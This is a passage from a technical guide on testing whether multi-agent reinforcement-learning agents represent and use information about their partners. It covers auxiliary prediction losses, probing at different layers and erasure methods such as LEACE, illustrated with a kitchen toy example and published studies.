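3. Look for stop-gradients, which PyTorch code usually writes as `detach` and JAX code as `stop_gradient`. Note which layers each one protects and whether it always applies.
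4. In a recurrent agent, check whether the actor and the critic have one hidden state or two, and whether one encoder feeds both.
5. Look for value or advantage heads on the policy network, and for any step that trains it to imitate the critic. With an advantage head, check whether the partner's trait changes the advantages.
6. Check where the actor's starting weights came from. If the designer copied them from an agent with a shared torso, they may carry value information from that earlier training.
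7. Find the line that selects the finished agent's action. If it takes the highest Q value, there is no separate actor to probe.
8. Note the epochs for each network, the number of parallel environments and any limit on the size of the gradient. If one limit covers both networks together, a large value gradient shrinks the actor's updates, though it doesn't change their direction.
9. Confirm the reading with a test. Compute the value loss on one batch, send back its gradient alone, and print the size of the gradient at each layer that the actor uses. A zero at every layer, in every phase of training, means that the value loss can reach the actor only through the advantages and the data they lead it to collect.

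## Accounting for losses that predict the partner

A value loss encourages the agent to represent a partner trait only if the trait affects returns. A loss that predicts the partner can also cover details that affect neither the agent's best action nor its returns, because designers can record what the partner saw, did and earned during training and train the network to predict any of it.

### How a prediction loss changes the torso

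In the kitchen example, suppose the designer adds a head to the torso that the actor and the critic share, and this head predicts which way the partner will step when the cooks meet. One unit in the torso outputs z = u × s, where u is an adjustable weight and s is +1 for a partner who steps left and −1 for one who steps right. The new head gives the correct side a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−wu)), where w is a weight in the head. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is −log of that probability.

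At u = 0, the head gives each side a probability of 50%, and the loss is 1 bit. At u = 0.5 and w = 1, it gives the correct side a probability of 62%, and the loss falls to 0.68 bits. The gradient with respect to u, using natural logarithms, is −w(1 − 0.62) = −0.38. If the designer gives the loss a weight of 0.1, the update raises u by 0.038 times the learning rate. The gradient shrinks as the predictions improve but never reaches zero, so training keeps making the habit easier to read from the torso.

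The action head also receives the same unit's output, but the habit has no effect on the reward. The policy gradient therefore pushes any weight on the unit towards 0, as it did with the unit for pace. When the designer deletes the prediction head after training, the torso still encodes the habit, but the actions do not depend on it.

In a recurrent agent, the loss also trains the memory to store the habit, just as a value loss can train it to store the pace.

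### What each target requires

The grouping method from the section on requirements also works for predictions. The table applies it to four possible targets in the kitchen.

| What the loss predicts | Traits required | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The side the partner steps to | Side-stepping habit | 1 |
| The reward if the partner gets job A | Better job, pace | 2 |
| The colour the partner sees on its own name tag | Name tag | 1 |
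| Which of the 16 partners this is | All four traits | 4 |

The earlier agent with a state-value critic and a side-step loss, from which a probe recovered all four traits, had an unexplained surplus of 1 bit, the name tag. If the designer had trained it to identify the partner instead, the probe would give the same readings, but the unexplained surplus would be 0. A report that says only that the agent had "a partner-prediction loss" therefore omits what the loss trained the agent to predict, which determines the unexplained surplus.

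The drop in loss does not measure how many bits the agent needs. Suppose partners step to their usual side only 90% of the time. Knowing a partner's habit cuts the average loss from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, a drop of 0.53 bits. To predict best, the agent still needs to know which habit the partner has, which is a full bit.

### Where the gradient goes

Published methods differ in what they predict and in which layers the prediction loss trains. *Agent Modeling as Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor, 2019) presents two agents, AMS-A3C and AMF-A3C, that predict the partner's action. In LIAM, from *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2020), an encoder reads the agent's own observations and actions, and a decoder reconstructs the partner's. SAD, a method for the card game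 Hanabi from *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019), has an optional loss for predicting the agent's own hidden cards. BEPAL, from *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025), predicts teammates' movements and rewards.

Another approach uses a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will change so that the agent can train on simulated episodes. *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Deihim, Alonso and Apostolopoulou, 2025) introduces MATWM, a world model with an added module that predicts teammates' actions.

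| Method | Layers that the prediction loss trains | Do the policy or value losses train them too? |
|---|---|---|
| AMS-A3C | All layers below the heads | Yes |
| AMF-A3C | Image layers and a separate branch for the partner | Yes |
| SAD with the extra loss | The recurrent core | Yes |
| BEPAL | The input layers and the recurrent core | Yes |
| LIAM | The recurrent encoder | No |
| MATWM | Only the module that predicts teammates' actions | No |

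In AMF-A3C, the output of the partner branch multiplies the features that the actor and the critic use, so partner information can affect the action. Suppose the branch outputs 2 for a partner who steps left and 1 for one who steps right, and this output multiplies the better job's scoring margin over the other. An agent that always takes the top-scoring job acts the same with both partners. But if it samples its job from a softmax with margins of 2 and 1, it chooses the better job 88% of the time with the first partner and 73% with the second. More training would shrink this difference, because larger margins increase reward with both partners. Until then, the partner's step direction affects the agent's choice of job, even though the agent doesn't need it to choose well.

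LIAM's policy takes the encoder's output as input, but the actor and critic losses do not change the encoder. Reward can affect it only through the situations the agent encounters under its policy. A probe of the encoder's output therefore measures what the encoder learned from the reconstruction loss, even if the policy uses little of it. In Papoudakis and colleagues' implementation, the actor and critic share all their hidden layers, so the layers after the encoder also receive the value gradient. To find out what reached the actor, an experimenter has to probe those later layers as well.

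MATWM has a stop-gradient between the encoder and the module that predicts teammates' actions. Deihim and colleagues put it there to keep noise from teammates' partly random actions during training out of the encoder. Another loss, for predicting the agent's own next observation in compressed form, can still train the rest of the world model to encode the partner. If the partner is visible, that observation depends on which way the partner steps, so this loss rewards the model for encoding how the partner tends to move.

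MATWM's actor also takes the predicted teammate actions as input. This doesn't show that the actor uses them, since it may give them no weight. MATWM won an average of 61.1% of its games across 12 StarCraft maps, compared with 57.1% for the next-best world model, but the two systems differ in much more than the teammate predictor. Deihim and colleagues also removed MATWM's components one at a time, and they report that the results support including each one.

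### Predicting one partner's actions

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues started from A3C, an actor-critic algorithm in which many copies of the agent play in parallel and send their gradients to one network. With a single partner, their loss is:

L = L_A3C + λ × L_partner

L_partner is the cross-entropy between the partner's actual actions and the predicted ones. Fixed values of the weight λ ranged from 0.01 to 0.5.

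In the cooperative task, two agents have to stand on either side of an object and carry it to a goal. One scripted teammate was hesitant and moved partly at random, while the other was stubborn and preferred a particular path once it had grasped the object. For the first 30,000 episodes, agents with and without the loss earned similar rewards. AMS-A3C then earned more than plain A3C, and the difference was statistically significant from episode 60,000 with the hesitant teammate and from episode 90,000 with the stubborn one. In a small version of the bomb-laying game Pommerman, agents trained for 6 million episodes, and the advantage over plain A3C became significant after 3.5 million for AMS-A3C and 5.5 million for AMF-A3C.

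Each training run used a single partner, so the target did not require the agent to tell partners apart. The network could store that partner's behavior in its weights, where a probe can't find it, as with the agreed door in Dec-Tiger. These results are therefore evidence about predicting a familiar partner's moves, not about inferring what kind of partner the agent has met.

The schedule for λ matters too. With the stubborn teammate, the best results came either from a fixed weight of 0.1 or from a weight that started at 1 and shrank quickly through repeated multiplication by 0.999. After 7,000 multiplications, the weight is below 0.001, so an experimenter who looked only at the last stage of training would find the loss contributing almost nothing, although it had shaped the network earlier.

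Hernandez-Leal and colleagues also plotted the trained networks' internal states in two dimensions. AMS-A3C's states formed more clusters than plain A3C's, including one for moments when the agent was about to win. The researchers attribute this cluster to accurate prediction of the opponent's moves, but they identified it by colouring each state according to the critic's value estimate, so it could just as well reflect value information.

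### Targets that contain what the agent needs to know about itself

LIAM's clearest results come from the game double speaker-listener. Two agents and three landmarks each have a colour, and each agent has to reach the landmark that matches its own. Neither agent can see its own colour, but each can see the other's and send messages. The partner's observation includes the agent's colour, so a loss that reconstructs this observation trains the encoder to infer that colour.

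After ten steps, LIAM identified both its own colour and the partner's action with more than 90% accuracy. In one episode that Papoudakis and colleagues examined, a red agent's decoder favoured blue at step 7, and the agent headed for the blue landmark. It turned towards the correct landmark after seeing how its partner reacted to more messages. The agent's movement followed the decoded colour, which suggests that the policy used it. The colour is part of what the partner sees, but it is a fact about the agent itself. Reading "what the partner sees" from this agent with a probe therefore does not necessarily mean that the agent represents anything about what kind of partner it has.

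Papoudakis and colleagues compared LIAM with a recurrent agent that had no partner-prediction loss and with one that received the partner's observations and actions even after training. In all three environments, the learning curves, averaged over five runs, show that LIAM's final returns were closer to those of the fully informed agent than to those of the agent without the loss. LIAM and the agent without the loss also differ in a second way, because reward trains that agent's recurrent memory but not LIAM's.

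A better-controlled comparison kept LIAM's encoder and decoder but trained them to reconstruct the agent's own next observation and action. This version had the lowest returns of all those tested in double speaker-listener, so a rich training signal was not enough and the content of the target mattered. Leaving the partner's observations out of the target lowered the returns, as expected if the agent needed its colour. Leaving out only the partner's actions also lowered them, even though the target still included the colour. The policy may have used the predicted actions, or learning to predict them may have improved the encoder in other ways.

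They also trained an agent to identify which of ten fixed policies its partner was following. This agent nearly matched LIAM in double speaker-listener, but it fell further behind when they raised the number of policies to 100. Training an agent to identify its partner rewards it for learning every distinction between partners, useful or not, as in the last row of the table for the kitchen example.

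The decoder's inputs can also change what the encoder needs to represent. In a variational version of LIAM, Papoudakis and colleagues withheld the partner's previous observation from the decoder. With that input, the decoder could have copied the agent's colour from one step to the next, and the encoder would not have needed to represent it. An experimenter should therefore list the prediction head's inputs as well as its target.

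SAD's extra loss has a target of the same kind. In Hanabi, players cooperate to lay cards in order for a maximum of 25 points. They see everyone's cards except their own and must work out their own from hints. The partner sees the agent's cards, so the loss trains the agent to infer part of what its partner sees. It doesn't require any partner trait, because all the players in training share the same weights. Hu and Foerster trained each version 13 times and tested the best model from each set in 100,000 games.

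| Players | Score without the loss | Score with it | Games won without it | Games won with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.01 | 24.08 | 52.39% | 56.09% |
| 3 | 23.93 | 23.81 | 48.05% | 49.74% |
| 4 | 23.81 | 23.47 | 41.45% | 33.87% |
| 5 | 23.01 | 22.25 | 13.93% | 7.33% |

The averages over all 13 runs also fell with four players, from 23.27 to 22.78, and with five, from 22.06 to 21.47. The fall with three players, from 23.69 to 23.56, is small enough to be chance. With five players, the prediction loss made the runs more consistent and sometimes raised their scores during training, but it lowered their final scores. A Hanabi player needs to know about its own cards regardless of the number of players, so the effect of a prediction loss on the score does not reliably show whether acting requires the predicted information.

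### A loss intended to retain teammate information

BEPAL comes closest to making surplus partner knowledge an explicit design goal. Huang and colleagues write that their prediction tasks "encourage the retention of teammate information within the agent's hidden state". They reason that an agent trained only on reward might drop this information because it may not directly affect the agent's own reward, but they think it still matters for cooperative decisions such as when to communicate.

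At each step, a BEPAL agent combines what it sees with its teammates' messages and updates a recurrent hidden state. Single-layer heads turn this state into actions and a value estimate. During training, a belief decoder also reads it and makes two kinds of prediction:

- Motion: the positions and directions of all the agents over the next few steps, along with task details such as the location of the prey.
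- Reward: the total future reward of every agent.

The training loss is:

L = L_actor + 0.05 L_critic + (0.05/N) L_motion + 0.5 L_reward

N is the number of agents, and both prediction losses are squared errors. The decoder is removed after training, so the policy never receives its predictions, only the hidden state they helped shape.

Huang and colleagues tested BEPAL in two games, averaging results over five training runs. In predator-prey, agents that see only a 3 × 3 area search for a stationary prey and lose 0.05 points per step until they reach it. A teammate that needs ten more steps therefore has a future reward of −0.5, and predicting this requires estimating how far it has to go. In a football simulation, three attackers with limited vision try to score against a defender and a goalkeeper. BEPAL beat the earlier methods they tested in both games. On the largest predator-prey map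 without obstacles, it took 43.77 steps on average, while the best earlier method took 53.79.

Their ablation used the football game and a small predator-prey map with ten obstacles.

| Version | Football attempts that scored | Steps to finish predator-prey |
|---|---|---|
| Both predictions | 83.64% | 22.21 |
| Motion only | 72.97% | 24.52 |
| Reward only | 19.14% | 36.86 |
| Neither | 8.35% | 39.37 |

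These effects are large, but they do not show that the agents needed to know about their teammates. The motion target also includes the prey's location, which every predator needs, and the agent's own future path, so removing the motion loss removes training on all three. Huang and colleagues did not test a version that predicted the prey but not the teammates, which would separate their effects.

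In football, all the attackers receive the same reward, so an agent that predicts a teammate's future reward is also predicting its own, which the critic already does. The reward loss therefore acts as a second value loss with ten times the critic's coefficient. Some or all of the 10.7 points it added could come from better value estimates.

In predator-prey, games on the small map stop after 40 steps. Agents without the losses averaged 39.37 steps, so they almost never finished before the limit. Because they had barely learned the task, comparing their hidden states with those of the full agents would mix the effect of the losses with the difference in competence.

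Huang and colleagues also found that agents performed better when their predictions were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.41 for motion and 0.55 for reward, averaged over the two games. They take this as evidence that the prediction training improves performance, but a better hidden state would improve both prediction and performance. A game in which someone finds the prey early may also be both easier to predict and quicker to finish. The correlation was higher for reward, whereas the motion loss mattered far more in the ablation. Huang and colleagues attribute the high correlation for reward to its close connection to the critic.

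An agent's hidden state is also the message it sends to its teammates. The hidden state could therefore contain information about one teammate that never affects the agent's own movement but helps another teammate. An experimenter has to count messages as actions before deciding that such information is surplus.

If a probe recovers a teammate's direction of travel from a BEPAL agent, the motion loss explains why that information is there, so it doesn't count as unexplained surplus. The agent may also need the information to act, since predators search faster if they avoid places their teammates have already covered. The published ablation can't show whether it does, because it changes what the agents learn rather than what a trained agent uses.

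### Does a higher reward show that the policy uses the predictions?

A prediction loss can raise the reward even if the policy doesn't use the predictions. In a version of the kitchen where the agent sees camera images, the torso has to locate the partner in the image before it can predict a side-step, and the same features help it identify which job the partner does well. Suppose that after equal training, an agent without the loss gives partners their better job 88% of the time and an agent with the loss does so 95% of the time. The average reward rises from 6.52 to 6.80, yet neither agent's choice depends on the side-stepping habit.

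A prediction loss can also help by making the network easier to train. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment by Suddarth and Kergosien in which adding a task removed local minima, the poor solutions where training gets stuck, from a small network. To test whether better visual features explain the kitchen agent's gain, an experimenter could replace the side-step loss with one that predicts where the partner is standing now. This prediction needs the same visual features but doesn't require knowing the partner's side-stepping habit. If the reward rises just as much, the gain did not come from forecasting side-steps.

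*MAWAM* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the argument more directly in a system that controls two to four robot arms. The system learns from demonstrations instead of rewards, and one network controls the whole team. The network reserves part of its internal state for future camera images. This part starts as random noise, and the network gradually refines it into predicted frames while computing the team's actions.

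Training without the loss for these future images cut success at placing food in a pot from 78% to 47%, although the network kept the same structure and amount of computation. Success on four other tasks fell by 1 to 6 percentage points. But when Fan and colleagues left the future images as unrefined noise in the finished system, success rates stayed similar on all eight tasks, so the robots did not need a finished prediction to act, even though learning to predict had helped them.

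Removing the reserved part altogether cut success from 95% to 0% in a four-arm relay and from 100% to 1% in passing a shoe. Fan and colleagues conclude that the network computes the team's actions in that part. But the network had never run without it during training, so the unfamiliar conditions may have caused some of the drop. A fairer test would erase only the information about the partner and leave the rest of the network working normally.

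A loss that predicts the partner can add partner information without raising the reward. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) reports that a loss for predicting other players' data made agents perform worse in almost every case, but such a loss still trains the network to encode the other players. Even direct access to the right information may not help. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) gave agents their teammates' true actions as an extra input. With one algorithm, the average return rose from 8.10 to 9.01 with unfamiliar teammates but fell from 2.57 to −0.45 on unfamiliar layouts.

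An experimenter should therefore use a prediction loss's target and gradient path, not its effect on reward, to decide what the loss explains. The same applies to language models, which are pretrained with a prediction loss.

### Opponent shaping

Some methods use partner information in training without asking the agent to predict anything when it acts. Opponent shaping takes into account that the partner is learning too, and trains the agent to influence what it learns. The best-known method is LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the agent's and the partner's weights, LOLA assumes that the partner will take one learning step:

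Δθ₂ = η ∇_θ₂ V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

V₂ is the partner's expected return and η is its learning rate. LOLA changes θ₁ to raise the agent's own expected return after the partner's learning step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). This calculation needs the partner's learning rule and either the partner's weights or an estimate of them.

The resulting policy may need none of this information. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with or exploit each other, a pair of LOLA agents learns tit for tat. Each copies the other's last move, so its policy requires only that move. A probe could therefore fail to find the partner's learning rate in such an agent even though training used that rate heavily. The result could differ for a shaping agent whose memory persists across the partner's updates, because its best action may depend on how far the partner has learned. The partner's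 progress would then be part of the acting requirement.

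## Testing which part of a trained agent uses the partner information

The training code shows which losses could have taught the network to represent a partner trait, but not whether the trained agent uses that representation. An experimenter who has only the trained weights can test this by editing the representation and recording which outputs change.

### Where to read the trait

A probe result means different things depending on the layer it comes from.

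| Reading point | What a successful probe supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shared torso | The trait is available to every head | Whether actions, values or predictions use it |
| Layers that only the actor uses | The trait has reached the layers that compute actions | Whether it changes any action |
| Layers that only the critic uses | The critic represents the trait | Whether the actor has it at all |
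| Recurrent state | The agent remembers the trait, or has just observed it | Whether later actions, values or predictions need it |

Probing several layers helps narrow down which part of the agent uses the partner information. If a probe finds the partner's pace in the torso but finds less of it in each successive actor layer, the pace probably has little effect on the action. However, a trait can stay readable in the actor's layers without affecting the action. Many agents also have no actor-only layers to probe, because each head is a single linear layer on top of the torso.

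### Three outputs, recorded separately

Suppose the shared torso of a trained kitchen agent has one unit for each trait, and each unit outputs +1 or −1. The better job is j (+1 for job A), the pace is p (+1 for fast), the side-stepping habit is s (+1 for left) and the name tag is c (+1 for red). Three linear heads read these units:

- Score for job A minus score for job B = 2j
- Value estimate V = 7 + 3p
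- Score for "left" minus score for "right" = 2s

The agent assigns the job with the higher score and picks at random if the scores are equal. A probe decodes all four traits perfectly, so its accuracy can't show that the agent uses them differently.

These heads are linear, so the experimenter can compare them without running an episode. If h is the torso's output and w is a head's weights, changing h to h′ changes the head's output by w · (h′ − h). Changing the partner from slow to fast raises p by 2, which raises the value estimate by 3 × 2 = 6 but doesn't change the difference between the job scores. With more than two actions, the experimenter should look at differences between the scores, because raising them all equally doesn't change the action probabilities.

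*COMPASS* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. It selects which internal components to edit by how closely their contributions align with a direction that affects the next word's scores. In deeper networks, this projection is only a first screen, and the experimenter still has to make the change and run the later layers to see its effect.

One such change is erasure, which in this kitchen means setting a unit to 0, its average over all partners. The table shows the results of erasing one trait at a time.

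| Trait erased | Job assigned | Value estimate | Predicted side-step | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Better job | 10 or 4 | Correct side favoured | 7 |
| Pace | Better job | 7 for every partner | Correct side favoured | 7 |
| Better job | Random | 10 or 4 | Correct side favoured | 5 |
| Side-stepping habit | Better job | 10 or 4 | Even odds | 7 |
| Name tag | Better job | 10 or 4 | Correct side favoured | 7 |

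Erasing the pace raises the squared value error from 0 to 9 but changes no actions. Erasing the better job makes the assignment random and cuts the mean reward from 7 to 5. Erasing the name tag has no effect on any output. This is consistent with incidental leakage, but also with a trait that mattered only early in training, such as the clumsiness in the section on requirements.

An edit that changes the agent's actions can raise the value error even when the value head's output stays the same. After the experimenter erases the unit that encodes the better job, the value head still outputs 10 for fast partners, but the agent now earns 10 or 6 with them at random. The squared error against these new returns rises from 0 to 8, although the value head does not use the erased unit. The experimenter should therefore compare the value estimates before and after the edit on the same states.

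If the designer has deleted the critic, the experimenter can fit a new linear value head to the frozen torso. This new head is a probe, so it can show that the torso contains enough information to predict returns, but not which information the original critic used.

### Erasing a trait from a real network

Real networks usually spread a trait over many units. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for removing it with the smallest average squared change to the states. The formula relies on a proof that no linear probe can beat a constant guess exactly when the average state is the same for every value of the trait:

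r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x])

Here x is a state and E[x] is the average state. W rescales the states so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P keeps only the directions related to the trait, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. In the kitchen with independent traits, applying this formula to the pace sets p to 0 and changes nothing else.

The guarantee covers only linear probes, and only the data used to fit the eraser. Suppose one unit outputs 0 for slow partners and +1 or −1 at random for fast ones. Its average is 0 for both, so LEACE doesn't change it, but a value head with a hidden layer could still compute the pace from it. If erasure has no effect, the experimenter should train a small nonlinear probe on erased states from new episodes before concluding that the agent doesn't use the trait. Later layers may also recover the trait through connections that bypass the edited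 layer. For deep networks, *LEACE* therefore describes erasing the trait at every layer in turn.

Any edit can disrupt a network, whatever information it removes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced the standard control of removing random directions, equal in number to those removed by the edit. They erased grammatical properties from the language model BERT and measured how often it predicted the right word. Erasing coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, cut accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions cut it only to 89.7%. A probe could also tell whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. But word prediction was 94.2% after erasing that property and 94.0% before, so BERT did not appear to use it at the layer tested.

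Elazar and colleagues used an eraser called INLP, which repeatedly trains a probe and removes the direction it finds. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, showed that INLP can remove far too much. Erasing the grammatical relations between words took 779 INLP projections and cut BERT's accuracy to 8.7%, but 779 random projections cut it to 4.7%. The test therefore gave no evidence that BERT used those relations. LEACE removed only 41 directions and cut accuracy to 86.8%, while removing 41 random directions left it at 93.7%.

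Erasure can also produce states that did not occur in training, since no kitchen partner has a pace of 0. *MidSteer* (2026) describes a way to flip a trait instead, by reversing its covariance with the state. In the kitchen, this changes p to −p, so the value head still receives an input of a kind that occurred in training, and its value estimate for a fast partner falls from 10 to 4.

### Swapping states between episodes

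Another way to avoid artificial states is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the network into another. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) used it on a model that processes images and text, copying the output of one internal component at a time from one input to another and measuring how much the gap between two answers' scores changed. A few components accounted for nearly all of the change, and most had almost no effect.

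An experimenter can take two episodes in which an agent has reached the same situation with different partners, then copy the agent's recurrent state from one episode to the other. In the kitchen example, suppose the original partner is fast and better at A. If the copied state comes from an episode with a slow partner who is also better at A, the value estimate falls from 10 to 4 and the agent still assigns A. If the slow partner is better at B, the agent assigns B instead, and an experimenter who meant to vary only the pace might wrongly attribute the change in assignment to pace. The two partners should therefore match on every trait except the one being tested.

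Even matched episodes differ in small ways, such as where the partner stood a moment earlier. The experimenter can measure the effect of these differences by swapping states between episodes whose partners have identical traits. A swap between episodes whose partners have different traits is evidence about the trait only if it has a larger effect than this baseline.

### When erasure damages another trait

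*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can rely on features of a correlated trait even when the target trait's own features would give perfect accuracy. Removing the probe's direction then damages the network's representation of both traits, which can be mistaken for evidence that the network used the target trait.

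Suppose a pace probe gives a weight of 0.8 to the pace unit, whose value is p, and 0.6 to the better-job unit, whose value is j. Removing the probe's direction changes the better-job unit's value from j to 0.64j − 0.48p. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives the general rule that removing one direction leaves 1 − ρ² of another direction's squared length, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between them. Here ρ is 0.6, so 64% of the squared length of the better-job unit's direction remains.

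The agent still gives the better job the higher score. The margin is 0.32 with fast partners who are better at A and slow partners who are better at B, and 2.24 with the rest. If the agent sampled its actions from a softmax, it would choose the better job 58% of the time with the first group and 90% with the second, instead of 88% with everyone. An experimenter could easily conclude that the policy had used the partner's pace all along.

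A better eraser doesn't fully solve the problem if the traits are correlated among the partners themselves. Suppose 80% of fast partners are better at A and 80% of slow partners are better at B. LEACE sets the pace unit to 0 and changes the job unit to j − 0.6p. Among partners who are better at A, the job unit becomes 0.4 for fast ones and 1.6 for slow ones. The job scores now depend on the pace, and anyone who knows which job a partner is better at can still read the pace perfectly from the job unit.

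He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is general. When two binary traits are associated, any edit that hides the first from linear probes, both overall and within groups that share the second, also destroys the linear signal for the second. In tests on 85 pairs of facial attributes, information about the erased attribute remained within groups after LEACE in all four image models.

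The eraser from He and colleagues removes only the differences within each group. In the kitchen, each group contains the partners with the same better job, because acting requires knowing that job. The eraser can leave j alone and replace p with 0.6j, the average pace of partners with that better job. The actions stay the same. The squared value error rises to 5.76 instead of 9, because the better job still gives some information about the pace.

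To detect damage, the experimenter should probe the other traits before and after the edit. Elazar and colleagues instead gave the erased labels back as extra inputs, retrained the layers that follow the edit, and measured how far performance recovered. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so INLP had removed other useful information too. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored accuracy to more than 96% after LEACE. With an agent, the experimenter should retrain a copy. Full recovery does not rule out damage, because the retrained layers may use the labels to make up for other losses.

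Fitting the eraser on episodes with equal numbers of every trait combination removes the correlation between traits from the data. The network may still store them along overlapping directions, so the checks are still needed.

### When the probe learns the task itself

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks, the random-label check from the opening section. In their version, each word in the vocabulary gets one fixed random label. A linear probe predicted parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random labels with 71.2%. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real task but made the probe much better at memorizing labels, so the linear probe's result is more informative.

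For an agent, the matching control gives each partner a random label that stays the same in every episode. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on such labels can only come from the probe. In the kitchen, a state that contains all four traits identifies which of the 16 kinds of partner is present. A nonlinear probe can learn any fixed labelling of those 16 kinds, so a high control score may reflect what the state contains as well as what the probe memorized. Testing on trait combinations absent from the training data helps distinguish a probe that reads the pace, which should still work, from one that memorized labels, which should not.

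A probe can also seem to detect a partner's pace when it detects only the time step. This can happen if episodes with slow partners last longer, because most late steps then come from those episodes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for the same problem in language models by shuffling the real labels among states at the same position in a sequence. An experimenter can similarly shuffle partner labels among episodes at the same time step. If the probe does as well with shuffled labels as with real ones, its accuracy does not come from information about the partner.

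A probe may also decode the trait from observations that any network would pass along. Hewitt and Liang credit Zhang and Bowman (2018) with comparing trained networks to random representations. For an agent, the experimenter runs the same network with random weights on the recorded histories and trains the same probe. If the probe decodes 0.5 bits of information about the pace from the untrained network and 0.9 bits from the trained one, training added about 0.4 bits of decodable information. This baseline doesn't require retraining the agent.

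### Rare states and delayed effects

An agent may use a trait in so few situations that a test on typical situations misses it. In the variant where the agent can take back a wrong assignment, knowing the pace helps only after a mistake. Suppose mistakes happen in 1% of episodes and erasing the pace changes the decision in half of them. A test of 200 random episodes then has a 37% chance of showing no changed decisions. That result would rule out, with 95% confidence, only change rates above about 1.5%.

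The experimenter should therefore start some test episodes from the rare situations and report results by type of situation. Elazar and colleagues found that erasing information about where phrases end did not lower accuracy when BERT could see the word it had to predict. When they hid the word, the same erasure cut accuracy by 1.5 points, while erasing random directions cut it by 0.4. The effect can also vary by word class. In Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' analysis, erasing part-of-speech information by mean projection cut accuracy on conjunctions from 80% to 0 and left accuracy on verbs unchanged.

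In a recurrent agent, an edit can also affect behavior many steps later. Suppose the agent sees its partner fetch onions at step 3 and decides at step 12 whether to wait for the partner. Erasing information about the partner's pace at step 3 doesn't change what the agent does at that step, so the experimenter has to follow the episode to step 12. If the partner comes back into view before then, the agent may infer the pace again. Erasing this information at every step prevents that.

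Once an edit changes one of the agent's actions, its later observations change too. To isolate the effect on memory, the experimenter can therefore feed the same recorded observations to the edited and unedited networks and compare their action probabilities. Letting each network act freely then shows the total effect on behaviour.

### Interventions on reinforcement-learning agents

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) followed their edits through whole episodes. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. The agent has three recurrent layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the grid.

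They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". These probes did far better than probes given the raw observation, so their predictions were not simply derived from the board.

To test whether the agent used this information, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. At every step, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added the direction that pointed along the long route until the agent took it. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels of each type, made from 25 designs by rotation and reflection. As a control, they added directions of similar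 size from untrained probes. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five probes.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The trained probes did much better for boxes in the third layer than in the first, and they beat the random probes in every case. Still, random edits sent the agent the long way about 30% of the time in most conditions (with standard deviations of up to 38 points), so without this control, a 30% success rate could have been mistaken for evidence of planning.

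*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) uses a similar control in robots. The researchers silenced one internal feature at a time while the robot worked and compared features linked to particular events with randomly chosen ones. For some of their results, they concluded that the policy was broadly sensitive to edits and did not depend specifically on the event features.

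The blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* applies Bush and colleagues' method to a partner. Two agents on a 9 × 7 grid have to reach goals at the ends of three corridors, and neither sees the other's goal. A linear probe of one agent's recurrent state predicted the partner's corridor at chance level at the start, with an F1 score of 0.344, which rose to 0.903 by step 5. Adding the probe's direction to the state shifted the action probabilities slightly at that step, but the agent's later behaviour did not follow the injected corridor. Only edits towards the right-hand corridor had a larger effect than edits in a random direction, by a factor of 1.35.

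The author favors the explanation that the policy reads the partner's intent along directions the probe missed, but the policy may not use that intent. Collisions carry a penalty, so the partner's corridor could affect the expected return even where it doesn't affect the best move. The post reports no value estimates, which could have helped separate these explanations. It also describes a small personal project. Both agents shared one set of weights, which the author considers a serious confound.

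### Comparing the policy with the value

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compares values and actions directly in language models that navigate a 5 × 5 grid or shop on a simulated website. These models have no value head, so the researchers trained linear probes to rank the available actions by value. In the grid, the probe ranked the best move first while the model chose a worse one in 34% to 58% of states, depending on the model. The model chose the best move while the probe ranked a worse one first in less than 2% of states.

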